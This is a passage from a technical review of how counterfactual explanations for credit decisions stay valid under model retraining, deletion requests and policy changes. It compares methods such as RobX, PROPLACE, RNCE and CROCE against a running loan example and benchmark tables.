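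In the example, f is income minus 4.5 and g is income minus 4.7. The applicant falls short by 1.5 under f and 1.7 under g, and she needs 1.7 more income to satisfy both models, so the assumption holds for her with α = γ = 1. The models disagree by 0.2, which is also the extra income that the new model requires. The assumption fits tree ensembles less well because their scores are flat over wide areas, so someone can be just short of acceptance in score but far from it in income. Then α has to be large, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

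The bound also contains no density term and doesn't give the probability that advice based on f will satisfy g. The evidence for favoring well-populated regions therefore comes from experiments. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two methods that look for small changes with one that searches the latent space of an autoencoder, using two credit datasets and sets of models with similar accuracy. The autoencoder's counterfactuals required larger changes but more often stayed valid under almost all the other models. The exception was on HELOC, when counterfactuals made for a random forest were tested on linear models.

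One applicant in their data shows why. He had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. A method that minimised the change produced a counterfactual with one fewer delay of 30 to 59 days and two *more* delays of 60 to 89 days. The autoencoder's counterfactual had no late payments at all, which almost any credit model would favour.

### Cross-model validity in the NICE benchmark

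Brughmans and colleagues measured cross-model validity by checking whether counterfactuals made for a neural network also changed the decision of a random forest trained on the same data, and vice versa:

| Method | Made for the network, valid for the forest | Made for the forest, valid for the network |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour returned whole | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | 85.6% | 78.7% |
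| NICE, plausibility | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE, proximity | 68.7% | 62.8% |
| NICE, sparsity | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| GeCo | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| SEDC | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| CFproto | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Keane and Smyth | 43.4% | 40.4% |

The first two methods return a real record. They differ mainly in NICE's correctness filter, although they also scale distances differently. The filter removes records such as G = (3.5, 1), the defaulter whom the model accepts by mistake, and a second model may well not repeat that mistake. The gap between the two methods is 8.7 percentage points for the network but only 2.2 for the forest, probably because random forests classify nearly all their own training records correctly, so the filter removes few of them.

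Copying only some of a neighbour's values lowers validity. For the network, validity is 13 percentage points lower with the plausibility version of NICE than with the whole neighbour, and about 26 points lower with the proximity and sparsity versions. NICE stops copying values as soon as the decision changes, so its counterfactuals tend to end up near the decision boundary, where a second model is most likely to give a different decision.

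DiCE is an exception to the pattern. Its counterfactuals for the forest stayed valid 76.0% of the time, more often than those of the plausibility version of NICE, yet DiCE came last on distance to the five nearest training examples. Part of the explanation is that DiCE found a counterfactual for only 63.3% of inputs with the forest. The 76.0% must cover successful searches only, because validity could not exceed 63.3% if failed searches counted against it. As a share of all inputs, it would be roughly 48%. Even so, the counterfactuals DiCE did find often stayed valid without being close to the training data.

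### RobX: moving towards stable records

Dutta and colleagues look for stability directly. Their method, RobX, takes a counterfactual z from any other method and queries the model M at K random points around it. The stability score is the average output minus its standard deviation:

$$R(z)=\bar M-\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(M(z_k)-\bar M\bigr)^2},\qquad z_k\sim\mathcal N(z,\sigma^2 I)$$

A high score means that the model accepts nearly every point around z with high confidence. On the loan data, with σ = 0.1 and outputs of 0 or 1, the pocket point e scores about −0.1, the point (4.6, 1) scores 0.48 and C scores 1.

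If z scores below a threshold τ, RobX finds the nearest training examples that pass and moves z towards each of them until it passes too. It returns whichever result is closest to the applicant. With τ = 0.9 and steps that cover a tenth of the remaining distance, (4.6, 1) needs one step towards C and stops at (4.74, 1). That income of $47,400 would still meet the new threshold of $47,000. Starting from e, RobX takes seven steps, goes through the refusals and stops at about $48,000.

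The shrinking steps follow from the published pseudocode. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) found no public code for RobX and reimplemented it. It treats the shrinking steps as a probable typo and spaces the points evenly.

The guarantee applies to training examples that pass the test with τ above 0.5. It assumes that the new model's expected output at such a record exceeds the record's stability score, and that this output has a standard deviation of at most V. To refuse the record, the new model's output must fall more than τ − 0.5 below its average, and a standard inequality limits how often that happens:

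$$\Pr(\text{new model refuses})\le\frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}$$

With τ = 0.8, this is 10% for V = 0.1 and 31% for V = 0.2. But V describes models that don't exist yet, so a bank can only guess it from past retraining. The first assumption also presupposes that the score works. The theorem covers only the records themselves, while RobX usually returns a point on the path to one.

In their main test, Dutta and colleagues trained XGBoost on half of the training data and retrained it on the other half with slightly different settings. The results for HELOC were:

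| Starting method | Valid alone | Valid with RobX | Distance alone | Distance with RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | 18.7% | 100% | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| FOCUS | 29.5% | 100% | 0.21 | 1.52 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 35.1% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| FACE | 89.4% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.30 |

Dutta and colleagues say the cost increases only slightly for the first three methods, but it rises eightfold for Feature Tweaking. The 35.1% for retrieval is more surprising. The nearest accepted record is often one the model only just accepted, and this version of retrieval has no correctness filter. FACE did much better with records about three times as far away.

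In the same study, raising FOCUS's target output from above 0.5 to above 0.75 increased validity from 29.5% to 98.9% at a distance of only 1.13, but most of the counterfactuals became outliers. High-confidence counterfactuals can therefore be stable without being plausible, which may be what happened with DiCE.

### PROPLACE: searching among robust neighbours

*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (Jiang, Lan and colleagues, 2023) introduces PROPLACE, which guards against every change that moves each of a network's parameters by at most δ. For a given input, a solver computes the lowest score that any network changed in this way could give. If that score would still lead to acceptance, the input is robust.

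The method first finds the k nearest training examples that pass this test. It then searches the convex hull of those examples and the applicant, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The search repeatedly finds the closest point that every model on a list accepts, then adds to the list the permitted model that scores this point lowest. It ends when even that model accepts the point.

Take a linear version of the bank's model, with a score of income minus 4.5 and a weight of 0 on years in the job, and let δ = 0.05. The lowest possible score for income v and t years is

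$$0.95v-0.05t-4.55$$

C scores 1.10 in the worst case, so it is robust. With k = 1, the hull is the line from x to C. The first step gives an income of 4.5, which the worst model scores at −0.325. The next gives 4.84, which no permitted model rejects, so the applicant is told that she needs an income of about $48,400.

PROPLACE always finds a counterfactual if at least one training example is robust. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the search ends, but their upper bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. Restricting the search to the convex hull ties counterfactuals only loosely to the data, because an average of several records can fall in a gap between them.

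Jiang and colleagues tested counterfactuals for 50 refused inputs on each of four datasets, against ten networks retrained with additional data and ten retrained with 1% of the data left out. Every PROPLACE counterfactual stayed valid, compared with 49% to 89% of those from Wachter's method. RobX's counterfactuals also all stayed valid on the four datasets, but PROPLACE's were 20% to 28% closer to the original inputs. Every method was tuned to maximise validity after retraining, so a bank that can't see its future models should expect somewhat lower validity.

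A follow-up, *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), introduces RNCE, which returns the nearest training example that passes the same kind of test. RNCE can then move that example towards the applicant as far as the test allows.

### The same counterfactuals against eight kinds of change

Each of these methods did well in its own tests. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, put them through a common one. They trained five networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of every network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The table gives the average share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, with the distance from the input in brackets:

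| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |

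Choosing the nearest robust record instead of the nearest record adds between 1% and 19% to the distance and removes most of the failures. For a bank that already shows real cases, this looks like an improvement with little downside.

BetaRCE, a 2025 method, trains 32 models on random resamples of the data and looks for a nearby point for which a new model of this kind would very probably give the desired outcome. On Wine Quality it beat retrieval on both validity and distance, so a method can get stability from the data without returning a training example or moving toward one.

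RNCE's guarantee covers small parameter changes but not retraining. Small parameter changes altered only 0.95% of the networks' test predictions, compared with 4.57% for retraining from a new random start and 4.92% for retraining on a resample. RNCE still succeeded under retraining, which Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute to the way they retrained rather than to the guarantee. APΔS, another method with a guarantee for small random parameter changes, kept 94% of its Breast Cancer counterfactuals valid under such changes but only 11% after retraining from a new random start.

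Networks with nearly the same predictions can have very different parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units changes many weights but no predictions. RNCE used a limit of 0.005 on the change in each parameter, whereas independently trained networks on Breast Cancer differed by more than 0.6. In a small trial, Kostrzewa and Zięba gave APΔS a limit that large, and it found no counterfactuals.

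*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) presents CROCE, which combines density with agreement between models. CROCE trains 40 models on resamples and labels each training example with its level of agreement, the models' average probability of acceptance. A normalizing flow then learns where records with each level of agreement lie, and CROCE searches for a close point in a dense region where agreement is at least γ.

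The comparison with PPCEF, which uses a similar density model but ignores agreement, shows that lying in a well-populated region was not enough to keep counterfactuals valid. On HELOC, PPCEF's counterfactuals for a neural network were closer to real accepted records than those of RobX at its lowest workable threshold. But only 65.4% stayed valid for networks trained on other records, compared with 78.6% for RobX and 97.7% for CROCE with γ = 0.9. With logistic regression, validity fell to 41.7% for PPCEF and 43.3% for this version of RobX. RobX reached 99.6% with a stricter threshold, but at more than three times the distance.

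BetaRCE scored 79.2% in the neural-network test, compared with 97.8% in the later benchmark. The two studies differ in several ways. For example, Kostrzewa and colleagues trained the new models on entirely separate records.

Two other methods define possible model changes differently. *ElliCE* (2026) seeks counterfactuals that hold for every model in an approximate set of nearly equally accurate ones. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) encourages plausible counterfactuals and gives a guarantee for model changes of a stated size, such as the effect of adding 5% more data.

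### When a customer withdraws her record

A legal request to delete data may also lead to retraining. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and some legal scholars argue that using a model trained on deleted records could be unlawful. If C has her record deleted, advice based on it may no longer work. Suppose the bank uses a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. Without C, the closest record to (6, 1) is r2, a refusal, so an applicant who had doubled her income to match C would now be refused. In a denser region, other accepted customers would probably have kept the decision the same.

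Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, worked out which deletions do the most damage. For linear regression with data matrix X, deleting record i changes the weights by

$$d_i=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}$$

where r_i is the model's error on the record and h_i measures how unusual the record is. The score of a counterfactual can change by at most its length as a vector times the length of d_i. Unusual records that the model fits badly therefore matter most.

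The search deletes the record whose removal invalidates the most advice, refits the model and repeats. On data about law students and HELOC applicants, deleting five records invalidated up to 95% of the advice from a linear model. For a model that approximates a very wide neural network, it took about nine. The abstract gives a figure of only two records. Random deletions invalidated far less of the advice. The methods that produced the advice aim for a target score, here the median, so many counterfactuals probably sat close to the threshold, where a small shift in the model could invalidate them together.

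These are worst cases, since people who ask for deletion don't coordinate to cause the most damage, though they may not be a random sample either. None of the methods tested returns real records. Leaving the most influential records out of training reduced the invalidation rate by up to 6 percentage points. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023) proposes ROCERF, which generates counterfactuals that are guaranteed to be robust to model updates following deletion requests.

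### New data, new policy and corrected labels

Models trained on the same records share any errors or outdated information in them. Suppose interest rates rise and customers on $50,000 begin to default. D's record still shows that he repaid, so every model trained on the old data may accept him, and his cross-model validity would be perfect. A policy change can also make the records outdated overnight. If the bank stops lending to anyone with less than two years in the job, C's profile fails and D's passes, regardless of what the old data suggested.

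Corrected labels are a particular problem for grounded methods. If the bank discovers that C defaulted, then NICE's filter, the connection test and any ensemble trained on C all relied on a false label. Kostrzewa and Zięba flipped labels at random in their benchmark, whereas a real correction might affect one kind of customer, such as everyone from a branch that recorded repayments wrongly.

No method can protect against every change. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble there is another that invalidates all of its counterfactuals for a dataset. They add that after a drastic change, such as one caused by a shift in the economy, it may be better for the old and new models to have different counterfactuals.

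A bank could instead keep a list of the counterfactuals it has issued and honour them under the new model. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and treats near-identical people differently. Of two applicants with an income of $46,000, only the one who had previously been told that this was enough would get the loan. But an applicant who spent a year following the bank's advice would at least get the decision it described.
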